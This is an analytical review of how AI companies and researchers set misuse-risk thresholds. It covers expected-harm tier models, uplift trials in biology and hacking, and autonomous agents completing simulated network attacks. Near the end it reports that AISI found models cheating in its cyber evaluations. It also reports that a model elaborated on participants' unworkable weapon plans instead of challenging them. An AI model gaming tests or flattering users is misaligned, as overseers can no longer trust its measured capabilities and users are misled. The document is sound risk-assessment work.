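One advantage of starting from risk is that companies have to consider how likely the harm is. Koessler and colleagues reviewed the companies' frameworks in 2024 and found that companies setting capability thresholds seemed to focus mostly on whether a capability could cause large-scale harm. This focus is close to the worst-case position, and it can make thresholds too strict if few attackers would have access to the capability or want to use it.

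A tiered model can convert a harm limit into a capability level for each kind of actor. Suppose a regulator allows an AI model to add $30 million of expected harm a year, split equally between three tiers of actor. If the AI doesn't change the number of attempts a year (N) or the damage per success (h), the largest acceptable absolute increase in each tier's probability of success is $10 million divided by N × h. The numbers below are invented.

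| Attacker | Attempts per year | Damage per success | Success without AI | Highest acceptable success with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | 20,000 | $10,000 | 2% | 7% |
| Criminal groups | 500 | $1 million | 30% | 32% |
| State operations | 10 | $200 million | 60% | 60.5% |

Suppose experts judge that amateurs would exceed 7% with an AI that can solve the third of five benchmark tasks, criminal groups would exceed 32% with one that can solve the fourth, and states would exceed 60.5% only with one that can solve the fifth. The model's capability threshold is then the third task if anyone can use it, or the fourth if the company checks its customers' identities well enough to keep amateurs out.

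Modelling the whole range of attackers has an advantage over assuming a single one, because most safeguards don't stop everyone equally. Anterola and colleagues guess that restricting a model to vetted customers would cut the added harm from amateurs to 0.1% of what public access would cause, but the added harm from the strongest states only to 9%. They have no measurements to support these figures, though it seems right that vetting would hinder states less, since a state can set up a convincing front company.

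The example also shows how demanding the method is. No trial could detect a rise from 60% to 60.5% among state hackers. If the AI tripled the number of attempts by amateurs, their highest acceptable success rate would fall from 7% to about 2.3%, so the AI could exceed the limit while hardly improving anyone's chance of success.

### A cyber threshold but no biological one

Anterola and colleagues tried to use expected harm to derive minimum thresholds that every company could share. A model would cross their provisional threshold for cyber attacks by completing a whole 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network at least some of the time. No model before 2026 had done this, but by the time they published, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had succeeded in two of ten runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in six of ten. Both models would have triggered safeguards under a shared minimum. In practice,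 GPT-5.5 triggered them under OpenAI's framework, but Mythos Preview triggered none under Anthropic's policy, which has no cyber threshold.

The proposal requires the lower end of a confidence interval for the completion rate to be above zero, so that the verdict doesn't depend on a single lucky run. But it uses the Clopper–Pearson interval, whose lower end is above zero whenever a model succeeds even once, so one lucky run would still be enough. The more runs the testers do, the more likely a weak model is to cross the threshold.

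The threshold doesn't name an attacker, but it does limit each run to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Models do better with more tokens, and researchers have found no point at which the improvement stops, so an attacker with a bigger computing budget might succeed with a model that failed the test.

The cyber threshold doesn't depend on the sum over tiers. Anterola and colleagues base it on the change from no completed attacks to some, and say it would stand even if their harm estimates changed. They use those estimates to argue that the change matters and to compare ways of releasing an AI model. So the paper is good evidence that a tiered model is useful for organising discussion about thresholds, but it doesn't show that one can derive a threshold from a harm limit.

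They decline to set a threshold for biology, partly because there are no useful attack frequencies. Cyber modellers can correct a bad guess using breach reports and databases of software flaws. But sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that modellers have to guess the number of attempts, the chance of completing one and the damage. The 28 biological attacks in Binder's database are of little help, because the thresholds concern mass-casualty weapons.

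Biology also has no equivalent of the simulated network. Anterola and colleagues found no test that covers the whole attack, that outsiders have validated and that the best models can't already pass. On one virology test, leading models score about 52% and experts about 22%, but the test covers only part of the work. Anthropic's trials with expert participants come closest to a complete project, but other researchers can't repeat them.

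The remaining gap is that no group of experts has published estimates of how much AI raises an attacker's chance of getting through acquisition, formulation and delivery, the stages that currently limit a biological attack most. Without such estimates, a modeller would have to rely on results for the planning stage.

Anterola and colleagues describe a possible biological threshold for use once the estimates exist. A model would cross it if, at the 90th percentile of the simulations, AI multiplied the chance of completing an attack by a factor fixed in advance, such as two, with the gains concentrated in the limiting stages. Using the 90th percentile restores some of the caution of a worst-case assumption, because a 10% chance of a doubling would be enough. The factor of two measures relative uplift, which is an odd choice for a method that starts from expected harm. Koessler and colleagues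 recommend expressing added risk in absolute terms, because the same percentage increase means far more extra deaths from heart attacks than from shark attacks.

### How far to trust the total

A risk model with dozens of guessed inputs can produce a very precise answer. Anterola and colleagues estimate that public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add $67.90 billion in harm a year, but they scale that figure to an estimate of existing cybercrime that ranges from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Their two estimates of the success rate for one kind of attack by their middle tier of attackers also differ about sevenfold. They acknowledge both problems, and that they haven't yet replaced their single values with ranges, as SaferAI recommends.

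SaferAI defends using numbers because people can prove them wrong. If a company predicts that an AI model will "significantly" increase cybercrime, almost any outcome fits. One of SaferAI's risk models predicts a substantial rise in ransomware attacks per criminal group once AI systems master a particular hacking benchmark, and SaferAI expects security firms to notice the rise. If it doesn't happen, something in the risk model is wrong. This is a good argument for using numbers to assess cyber attacks, although AI abilities and criminal habits change so quickly that it may be hard to tell what caused a rise. The argument is much weaker for biological attacks, because decades could pass without one that tests the prediction.

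SaferAI's ranges describe how unsure the experts are about the average, not how much outcomes vary from year to year, so they probably understate the risk from rare disasters. SaferAI recommends modelling such disasters separately.

The number of willing attackers is also unknown, but a modeller can partly work around this by calculating how many attempts it would take for the harm to become unacceptable. If beginners would have to make far more attempts than history suggests, a government can judge whether that is plausible. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies know most about what their models can do, while governments hold the intelligence on attackers' numbers and motives. With a tiered model, each at least knows which numbers to ask the other for.

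The tiers are also somewhat arbitrary, and attackers within a tier can differ enormously. Suppose a tier contains ten capable attackers, who succeed half the time and cause $10 million of damage per success, and 90 weak ones, who succeed 1% of the time and cause $100,000. If each makes one attempt, the expected harm is about $50 million. A modeller who averaged the success rate and the damage per success separately across all 100 attackers, then multiplied the two averages by 100 attempts, would get only $6.4 million. The modeller can correct this by averaging damage over successful attacks, most of which come from the capable ten, or check for it by splitting the tier and seeing whether the estimate changes.

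Adding up harm across all attackers can also let frequent small harms outweigh rare large ones. In the cyber model, the two lowest tiers account for about 73% of the added harm, mostly through fraud and simple malware. Anterola and colleagues concede that this is partly because they chose the model's inputs to match a global total. They also left out AI's help to defenders, which they think is most advanced against these attacks. But even with perfect inputs, 100,000 frauds of $10,000 would count the same as one $1 billion disaster, and many people would want to guard more strongly against the disaster.

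Other industries deal with this by setting several limits. Koessler and colleagues found that many regulators set one limit for the risk of an individual's death and another for events that kill many people at once. An AI regulator could set separate limits for fraud, for attacks that kill dozens and for attacks that kill thousands. The modeller would still estimate every tier, but a fall in fraud couldn't offset a rise in the chance of a pandemic.

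### Who sets the limit

Khlaaf and Myers West object that AI companies' risk thresholds depart from established safety practice. Chauncey Starr, who pioneered risk analysis for nuclear power, thought that in a democracy technical experts should quantify risks and society should decide which ones to accept, but AI companies do both. Their frameworks also lack the numerical targets that safety engineers use. For example, the strictest of the four standard safety integrity levels requires a protective system to fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed. A promise that a model won't cause a "large-scale catastrophe" includes no such number and doesn't define what would count as a catastrophe.

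They also criticise companies for replacing hazard analysis with capability tests. In a hazard analysis, engineers work out how a particular system could cause harm in a particular setting. A capability test measures what a model can do in general, without covering where it is used or how it could lead to harm.

A tiered risk model answers part of this criticism, since it specifies who attacks what, by which steps, and how much harm results. The comparison with engineering is limited, though, because engineers can test a valve thousands of times without it looking for a way round the test, as an attacker would. Khlaaf and Myers West are mainly concerned with AI inside military systems and critical infrastructure, where the AI itself might fail, but their point about who decides applies equally to misuse. A company that chose the tiers, hired the experts and set the limit could produce a calculation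 that looked like nuclear safety analysis but lacked its public scrutiny.

Koessler and colleagues agree that regulators have the most legitimacy to set risk thresholds, but regulators would have no obvious number to copy. In one survey the paper cites, the acceptable annual chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion across industries and countries. The strictest limit was 100,000 times lower than the loosest, so a regulator who borrowed a limit would get a very different threshold depending on which one they chose.

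## Whether novices or experts gain more from AI: evidence from biology

Arguments about which attacker to assume depend partly on who gains most from AI. Researchers have begun to measure this by giving some people an AI model and others only the internet. Most of the evidence so far comes from beginners, and most of it concerns written work.

### Beginners in a laboratory

The largest laboratory trial is the 153-person study that CSIS contrasts with written protocols, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Its participants, recruited around Boston, had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. About 81% were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use AI and the web, and 76 to use the web alone. The AI group had the leading models from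 Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

Participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The main outcome was whether they completed three tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence: keeping human cells alive, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. They knew the goals but got no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

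Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three tasks, compared with five in the control group (6.6%). The relative uplift was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore consistent with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6.

Too few participants succeeded for the study to reliably detect a benefit from AI, a problem known as a floor effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but the control group had only five successes. The AI group would have needed 13, or about 2.6 times the control group's rate, for a statistically significant result. The researchers calculate that if AI had really doubled the odds of success, the study would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. Raising that chance to 80% would have taken more than 300 people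 per group.

The baseline was much higher for cell culture, the first of the three tasks. In the control group 55.3% succeeded, compared with 68.8% in the AI group, a difference that was not quite statistically significant (P = 0.059). The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who stayed for nearly the whole study, the success rates were 62.5% and 79.7%, a statistically significant difference, but leaving out the dropouts makes that comparison less reliable.

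In the full cell-culture results, AI multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8. If it had done the same for the whole series of tasks, about 11% of the AI group (eight or nine people) would have finished, and the trial would probably have missed the effect. The gain may have been clearest in cell culture because enough people succeeded there without AI for the trial to detect a difference. But AI was probably also less useful for assembling DNA than for cell culture, because the models often gave participants incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials.

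Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all five tasks in the trial, an analysis they hadn't planned in advance. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A modest benefit is the most likely explanation, though the interval includes no benefit. The same statistical model estimates a relative uplift of only 1.32 for completing the sequence of three main tasks, so applying the 1.42 to each task and multiplying, which gives 2.9, would overstate the benefit.

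Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it, so they overestimated both the baseline and the uplift. This is a reason to doubt risk models that rely on expert judgement about laboratory work, although one trial can't show how large the typical error is.

The trial covers attackers who have very little skill but are not short of money. Participants had free use of a professional laboratory and its supplies, and about 156 hours to work in it. Someone planning an attack alone would have to obtain all this, a step the trial left out. The participants were more like new recruits to a well-funded group with no scientists.

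An earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American government research centre, is much too small to settle the question. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a harmless protein, a task of about three days. Five had only the internet, and five also had OpenAI's o1 model. One person in the internet-only group succeeded on the first attempt, compared with three in the AI group. If AI made no difference, a gap at least that large in the AI group's favour would still arise about one time in four. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, so the internet-only group's result isn't a reliable measure of what beginners can do with the internet alone.

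Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend choosing a task that almost nobody in the control group can complete, because an easier one may leave no room for uplift. That works if AI has a large effect, but a small or moderate effect is easier to detect with a task that a fair share of the control group can complete. In Hong and colleagues' trial, almost everyone failed, with or without AI.

### Beginners at a computer

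Gains have been much larger when beginners only had to answer questions or write code. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 people on eight sets of biology tasks. Ten had no science background and answered all the shorter questions, alternating between having AI and having only the internet. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. Each was assigned to one of those two conditions, usually for a single longer task. Time limits ranged from 90 minutes for many of the questions to 13 hours for the longest task.

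The researchers, mostly at the AI company Scale AI and the non-profit SecureBio, report that AI made beginners 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. This appears to be the fourfold gain that the *Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* quotes. But the interval is for an odds ratio, and the success rates show a smaller gain. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a relative uplift of about 3.4 and an absolute uplift of 12 percentage points. Since the same ten people answered all the shorter questions, the result may depend heavily on who they were.

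On a test of practical virology, beginners scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, while experts without AI scored 22.2%. Beginners with AI also scored higher than the experts on a test about human pathogens (41.3% to 31.0%), but lower on one about molecular biology (25.3% to 32.5%). The conditions favoured the beginners, who had up to 90 minutes per question, while the experts had 15 to 30. No experts used AI, so the study doesn't show whether beginners or experts gain more from it.

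On most of the tests, AI models working alone did better than beginners using them. In molecular biology, for example, the models scored 49.2%, almost twice the score of beginners with AI. Somebody who was better at using AI could therefore have gained more without knowing any more biology. An actor profile that describes only scientific skill would miss this difference in skill at using AI.

The benefit measured in the study may also depend on what the control group already has. For one long virology task, the researchers gave everyone the key scientific paper. The AI group scored 53.4% and the control group 58.2%, which the researchers consider statistically similar. They suspect that the AI would have helped mainly by finding the paper. This is plausible, but part of the instructions was accidentally missing and some models refused to help, so the result could have other causes.

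Gains were much larger at a computer than in the laboratory, and differences in participants' skill levels or AI models can't easily explain the gap. Both trials used beginners and models from around mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3, which had already outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026). The obvious difference is that laboratory work requires hands-on skill. Participants in both of Hong and colleagues' groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because they needed to see techniques rather than read about them.

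The length of a trial may also affect the result. A beginner with a search engine can't learn much virology in 90 minutes but can learn quite a lot in eight weeks. If AI mainly speeds up learning, a short trial will show more uplift than a long one, in which the control group has time to catch up. A patient attacker would then gain less from AI than a 90-minute test suggests.

Anthropic has tested whether AI helps people plan how to acquire a biological weapon. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists such a trial for Claude Opus 4 and none for six other developers. Contractors in groups of eight to ten had up to two days to write a plan, using either basic internet resources or the internet and a version of Claude without safeguards, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Zhang and colleagues describe such trials by Anthropic as novice trials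 that found notable uplift, which contributed to the company's decision to use stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4.

This trial covers only a beginner's planning, not the work needed to carry out the plan. Its groups were so small that one unusually able participant could noticeably change the average. The trial is useful as a warning, but it can't show whether beginners gain more than other people.

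### Trained biologists

Anthropic's trials with specialists are also small, but they include newer models. The Claude Mythos Preview system card describes a trial in which biologists with PhD-level training, but no background in weapons or defence, each had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders marked the protocols out of 96 and checked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure.

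| Who wrote the protocol | Number of people or runs | Mean critical failures (out of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview, safeguards removed | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview as an agent, safeguards removed | 5 | 4.0 |

Six biologists in the control group, who had only the internet, earned about 37% of the marks, compared with 64% for those with Mythos Preview, a relative uplift of about 1.7. Anthropic describes the improvement as significant but doesn't give a confidence interval in the text. If individual marks in each group had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points (an invented figure), the 95% interval for the relative uplift would run from roughly 1.2 to 2.5.

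For Opus 4.5, Anthropic had reported a relative uplift of 1.97. If that figure is also a ratio of marks, the measured uplift was lower in the second trial, even though the newer model's users made fewer critical mistakes. This may be because the second control group was better. The two control groups had 11 and six people, so chance alone could make their averages quite different. The Opus 4.5 participants also had four days to use their 16 hours, while the later groups had three. That might partly explain why biologists with Opus 4.6 made more critical mistakes than those with Opus 4.5.

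Nobody in the trial produced a complete protocol, and the best had two critical failures. The success rate on the outcome an attacker would care about most was therefore zero with and without AI. Partial marks avoid this floor effect, but they also count improvements that may be useless to an attacker. A biologist who goes from eight critical failures to four still has a protocol that doesn't work. Anthropic adds that the procedure would be difficult even for experts with a perfect protocol.

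Working as an agent without a biologist, Mythos Preview produced protocols with about as many critical failures as those that biologists wrote with its help. The agent had extra tools and there were only five runs, so this isn't a clean test of what the biologists added. But if they added little, a beginner could get almost as good a document from the same model. Beginners would then gain more than specialists on written work because they start from a lower baseline. The specialists' advantage would be in noticing mistakes and doing the experiments.

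PhD-level training doesn't guarantee that people will notice those mistakes. In another Anthropic trial, ten biologists with similar training had up to 16 hours to develop a plan for a catastrophic biological agent with Mythos Preview. The graders judged that no plan was both highly uplifted by the model and likely to succeed. They found cases where the model elaborated on a participant's unworkable idea instead of challenging it. The trial had no control group, so it is evidence about feasibility but not uplift.

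Tests of leading specialists have the opposite problem, a ceiling effect. Anthropic had more than a dozen experts work through attack scenarios with Mythos Preview, and they could consistently produce largely feasible plans. But the company thinks such experts can already produce credible plans without the model, so their success doesn't show that it helped. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on the experts' own ratings of how much the model helped, on a scale from 0 to 4. The median was 2, meaning that the model saved meaningful time. Only two biology experts gave it a 3, and nobody gave it a 4.

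Several experts independently observed that the model "helps most where the user knows least". This supports the idea that beginners gain most, but the apparent benefit may be partly an illusion. One expert warned that people find it harder to spot errors outside their own field, so bad advice there may seem more helpful than it is. The remark also came from specialists, who have laboratory skills and scientific judgement that beginners lack, so it may apply more to a virologist who needs some chemistry than to a student who needs help with everything. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, similarly suggests that experts in neighbouring fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge.

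These trials cover less of the resource range than the word "expert" suggests. The PhD-level biologists worked for about two days without a laboratory and were not weapons experts. The well-resourced team in Anthropic's CB-2 threshold could spend months checking and testing the model's suggestions, and might find and fix several of the critical failures in these protocols. Anthropic judged that the later Mythos 5 did not meet the CB-2 threshold, but found this much less clear than for earlier models.

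### Comparing skill levels under one protocol

OpenAI came close to a direct comparison in January 2024, when it tested GPT-4 with 50 biology experts and 50 students. Some in each group had only the internet, while others also had the model. On a ten-point scale, AI raised average accuracy by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students, and completeness by 0.82 and 0.41 points, respectively. These differences were not statistically significant, so the study is weak evidence that experts gain more. RAND's red-team study from the same year also included people with different levels of experience and found no significant effect of AI on their attack plans. Both studies are mainly of historical interest now, because the models were far less capable than today's and the participants did only written work.

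Hong and colleagues found no significant evidence in their trial that prior biology experience changed the effect of AI on cell culture (P = 0.27). But 84% of the participants scored ten or less on a 30-point scale of experience, so the trial mostly compared beginners with other beginners.

No published trial appears to have compared trained biologists with and without AI in a laboratory, or measured what beginners can do there with a 2026 model. Comparing results across the existing studies can't replace such trials. The beginners in Zhang and colleagues' study had a relative uplift of about 3.4, measured by accuracy on difficult questions, while the biologists in Anthropic's study had a relative uplift of about 1.7, measured by marks for a long document. The gap might disappear if the two groups did the same task.

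To compare novices and experts properly, researchers would recruit beginners, people with some laboratory training and specialists, then randomly assign people within each group to work with or without AI. Everyone would get the same laboratory and time, and everyone with AI would use the same model. The researchers would also have to teach participants to use AI well, or at least measure how well they used it, to separate skill with AI from skill in biology. They should report a baseline for each group so that readers can work out relative and absolute uplift.

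A single task probably wouldn't suit both novices and experts, because almost all novices would fail one hard enough to challenge experts. Researchers could avoid this by including stages of different difficulty and, as Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend, letting people attempt each stage even if they failed the one before. They would then see how novices in general do at the later stages, not just the few talented enough to reach them.

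Such a trial would also have to be large. Suppose AI multiplies beginners' odds of success by twice as much as specialists'. Even in the easiest case, where about half of each group succeeds, researchers would need about 260 people in each of four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is more than 1,000 people, half of them specialists, to compare just two skill levels. Grading how far people got, instead of whether they finished, could reduce the number. If the effect of AI differed between the two skill levels by half a standard deviation of the grades, about 125 people per group would be enough.

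Romero-Severson and colleagues doubt that formal hypothesis tests make sense for uplift, because people's aptitude and motivation vary so much. They would rather record in detail what each participant does at each stage. Their doubt seems too pessimistic for large trials, but keeping detailed records is good advice for small ones. A study with 20 people might not show whether beginners or specialists gain more overall, but it could still show that beginners get stuck handling cells while specialists get stuck on design, and whether AI helped either group get past those problems.

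## Whether novices or experts gain more from AI: evidence from cyber attacks

Researchers can compare skill levels more easily in hacking than in biology, because participants need only a computer and a simulated target. RAND has run a fairly large trial of this kind with chatbots from 2025, but by spring 2026 AI agents could do the same tasks with hardly any human help.

### RAND's trial of novices and technical users

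The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, commissioned RAND to measure how much AI helps people below expert level with offensive hacking. Aguirre and colleagues ran the trial between September 2025 and January 2026 with 157 participants. Some were novices and others were technical users, including people with some background in cybersecurity. Half had access to AI models such as GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the control group had no AI.

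Participants worked through three attack chains, each a series of questions leading to a complete attack. The tasks covered network operations, attacks on operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains with or without AI, so those results provide little evidence about who gains more.

On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Aguirre and colleagues call this limited evidence that novices gain more, and their uplift estimates for completing a whole chain were generally not statistically significant. If we assume that half the participants were novices, everyone attempted this chain and about half of each group completed it, the 95% interval for the 13-point gap would run from roughly −18 to +44 points, so the trial couldn't rule out that technical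 participants gain more.

Even if the gap is real, the AI wasn't necessarily better at helping novices. In an invented example where novices go from 20% to 38% and technical users from 91% to 96%, the AI multiplies both groups' odds by about 2.4. The technical users gain fewer percentage points only because they started close to 100%.

Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants, though neither figure was statistically significant. These figures leave out everyone who failed. If AI helped some weaker novices finish, but slowly, their times would raise the AI group's average time and hide part of the benefit.

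Aguirre and colleagues call novices' gains at the start of an attack "onboarding" uplift, and they advise companies' security teams to prepare for more persistent attackers. In the expected-harm formula, onboarding could increase both the number of serious attempts and the chance that each succeeds. A trial can measure only part of this effect, because the researchers have already recruited the participants and given them a target, so it can't show how many people would start an attack only if they had AI.

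The models refused at least one request from half the participants with AI, and 40% of those participants needed three or more follow-ups. Attackers using a model without safeguards wouldn't lose time to refusals, so the trial may underestimate their uplift.

*Script Kiddie Uplift* found clearer gains in a smaller study of 38 novices, who made 101 attempts at eight tasks (a "script kiddie" is an unskilled hacker who relies on other people's code). Novices with AI-written code got 0.88 of a step further on average than those with only the internet, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 1.71. An extra step may be of no use to an attacker who then gets stuck. The study did not include experts for comparison.

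### Competitions and ordinary work

Data from a hacking competition suggest instead that experts gain more from AI. Hack The Box, which runs hacking competitions and training, compared 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human-only teams over three days (Mitchell, 2026, *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*). AI-assisted teams completed up to 1.4 times as many tasks overall and up to 4.1 times as many among elite teams, but less-skilled teams did worse with AI.

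This wasn't an experiment, so the teams that used agents may have been more capable or motivated than the others, and the best of them had probably spent longer setting up their software. Still, a competition with 36 challenges leaves strong teams plenty of room to improve, whereas technical users in RAND's trial may have had little room to improve on the one chain people could finish. AI could plausibly help novices most with an easy task and experts most when there is a lot of difficult work.

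Aguirre and colleagues compare their results with the "skill-levelling" effects found in other studies, where AI narrows the gap between weak and strong workers. The best-known example is *Generative AI at Work* (2025), in which Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied about 5,000 customer-support agents as their employer gradually introduced an AI assistant. The agents resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Less experienced and skilled agents worked faster and better, while the most experienced and skilled ones worked slightly faster but slightly less well.

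In software development, by contrast, a randomised trial by METR in 2025 found that 16 experienced developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they believed it had sped them up. By early 2026 METR thought AI was probably making developers faster, but it considered its newer data unreliable, partly because some developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Cyber researchers may soon find it similarly hard to recruit technical people for a realistic control group that works without AI.

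Neither study transfers very well to attacks. The support agents could all do their jobs already, so the study measured speed and quality, not whether AI let people do something they otherwise couldn't. Their assistant was also trained on the company's own conversations, including those of its best agents, and no criminal beginner has an equivalent record of successful break-ins. METR's developers were working on large projects they knew very well, so AI could add little to their knowledge, while attackers often work on systems they have never seen. The support study makes it more believable that AI can pass on routine expertise, but it can't show that novices would gain more from AI when a defender is trying to stop them.

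### Who misuses AI in practice

Unlike trials, records of actual misuse include real criminals and states. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026 in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*. They scored each account's risk from 0 to 100, with up to 35 points for the attacker, including intent and technical sophistication, up to 35 for how far the model could enable the harm, and up to 30 for the actual or potential impact.

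Technical sophistication correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (r = 0.28), accounting for about 8% of the variation. The number of techniques an attacker used correlated no more strongly. The accounts with the highest scores tended to use AI for hands-on work inside a victim's network, while most others used it mainly to prepare for attacks. The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, though Anthropic's improved detection may explain part of the rise.

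Guru and colleagues conclude that technical skill is a weak predictor of how much uplift an attacker gets from AI. Their data can't really show this, because nobody knows what the same people would have achieved without Claude. They also acknowledge that the scores measure how concerning a case is and don't predict whether an attack will succeed. The correlation they found may be too low, because Claude graded the attackers' sophistication from their prompts and use of tools, and any errors in its grades would tend to weaken the correlation. The sample also leaves out attackers whom Anthropic didn't catch, who may be more skilled.

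The Chinese state-sponsored group that used AI for most of its espionage work in 2025 got the maximum risk score of 100, although it used about as many techniques as dozens of medium-risk attackers. Guru and colleagues think the difference was orchestration, since the group had built software that let the AI link the stages of an attack and carry them out. Their finding is a good reason to stop judging attackers by how many techniques they use. It is a weaker reason to ignore skill altogether, because building such software takes technical skill.

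CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, a 2026 commentary, argues that mid-level attackers benefit most from AI, citing an assessment by the security company CrowdStrike that moderately resourced actors are "highly likely to benefit the most." The reasoning is that these groups know enough to check and use the AI's output but used to lack the people to work quickly or on a large scale. Less skilled criminals often can't spot the mistakes in AI-written code. Leading states use AI mainly to refine what they could already do.

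The argument fits the odds model, in which attackers with an intermediate baseline gain the most percentage points, but CrowdStrike's assessment is a judgement rather than a measurement. "Moderately resourced" is also a strange description of North Korea, one of the examples, whose operations took in about $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, according to CSIS. North Korea had plenty of money, and AI seems to have reduced its need for skilled labour, for example by helping each worker hold three or four remote jobs under false identities.

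Practitioners disagree about who gains most. In Communications of the ACM's *AI Empowers Novices to Launch Cyberattacks*, Vakaris Noreika of Nord Security says that novices benefit more because they start from nothing. This seems to be a claim about relative uplift, while CrowdStrike's seems to be about how much damage groups can do, so both could be right.

*Threat Models* (2024), a chart from the AI security company Irregular, separates "expertise" upgrades from "scale" upgrades at each level of attacker. An expertise upgrade lets a technical non-expert run a complete attack, while a scale upgrade lets a state run far more operations. RAND's trial measured something close to an expertise upgrade, since everyone had the same few targets. A scale upgrade would appear mainly as more attempts per year, which a trial of individual success rates can't detect.

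### When the AI carries out the whole attack

All these comparisons assume that a person does much of the work, but RAND soon found that this was no longer necessary for its own test. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the trial's challenges to Claude Code, a program that lets Claude carry out tasks on a computer, using models available in April 2026. It solved every challenge in less than an hour, and the whole set cost under $20. The researchers put no meaningful cyber knowledge in their instructions and intervened only when a process got stuck.

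In the earlier trial, people had eight hours and almost never completed the harder challenges, even with a chatbot. If novices and technical users can both now complete them by starting an agent, both groups have gone from a success rate near zero to one near 100%, and their uplift no longer differs. This is an inference, because Sperisen and colleagues didn't recruit novices to run the agent. They also saw one model use progress that another model had left on a target, which would have made its task easier. But they needed so little skill to run the agent that a new trial with the same challenges would probably measure participants' ability to install software more than their ability to hack.

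AISI has tested AI agents on a much longer attack, which takes 32 steps through the simulated company network that Anterola and colleagues used for their proposed threshold. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. The table combines results from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* and *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report with CAISI, an American government centre. Each run had a limit of 100 million tokens.

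| Reported | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| August 2026 | The two best publicly released closed models | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |
| August 2026 | Kimi K3, a Chinese model released with open weights | 1 of 10 |

Anterola and colleagues used an earlier count of two for GPT-5.5. Ten runs are too few to rank the leading models, because the 95% interval for six successes in ten runs is about 26% to 88%. The increase from no successful models to several within a few months is much clearer.

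In December 2026, AISI reported results on a harder network called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to succeed. The slightly older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

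These tests depended little on the human operator's skill. AISI gave the models an objective and some starting access, and the models worked out the remaining steps themselves. A profile like RAND's OC1 is therefore hard to apply, because an amateur's expertise may no longer be a good indicator of what the operation can do.

Skill could still matter against a real organisation. The 32-step network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. Zero Energy had automated protection but no staff responding to the attack, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, as Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the result isn't evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. AISI thinks human steering could improve the agent's results,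 but it didn't measure by how much, or whether an expert would steer better than a novice. AISI also reported in July that it had found models cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, so some successes on such tests may not carry over to a real attack.

### Money for computing

If anyone can give the instructions, the attacker's results depend more on which model they can use and how long they can afford to run it. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed the 32-step attack with a budget below 30 million tokens. An assessor who had stopped every run at 10 million tokens would have wrongly reported that AI could not complete the attack.

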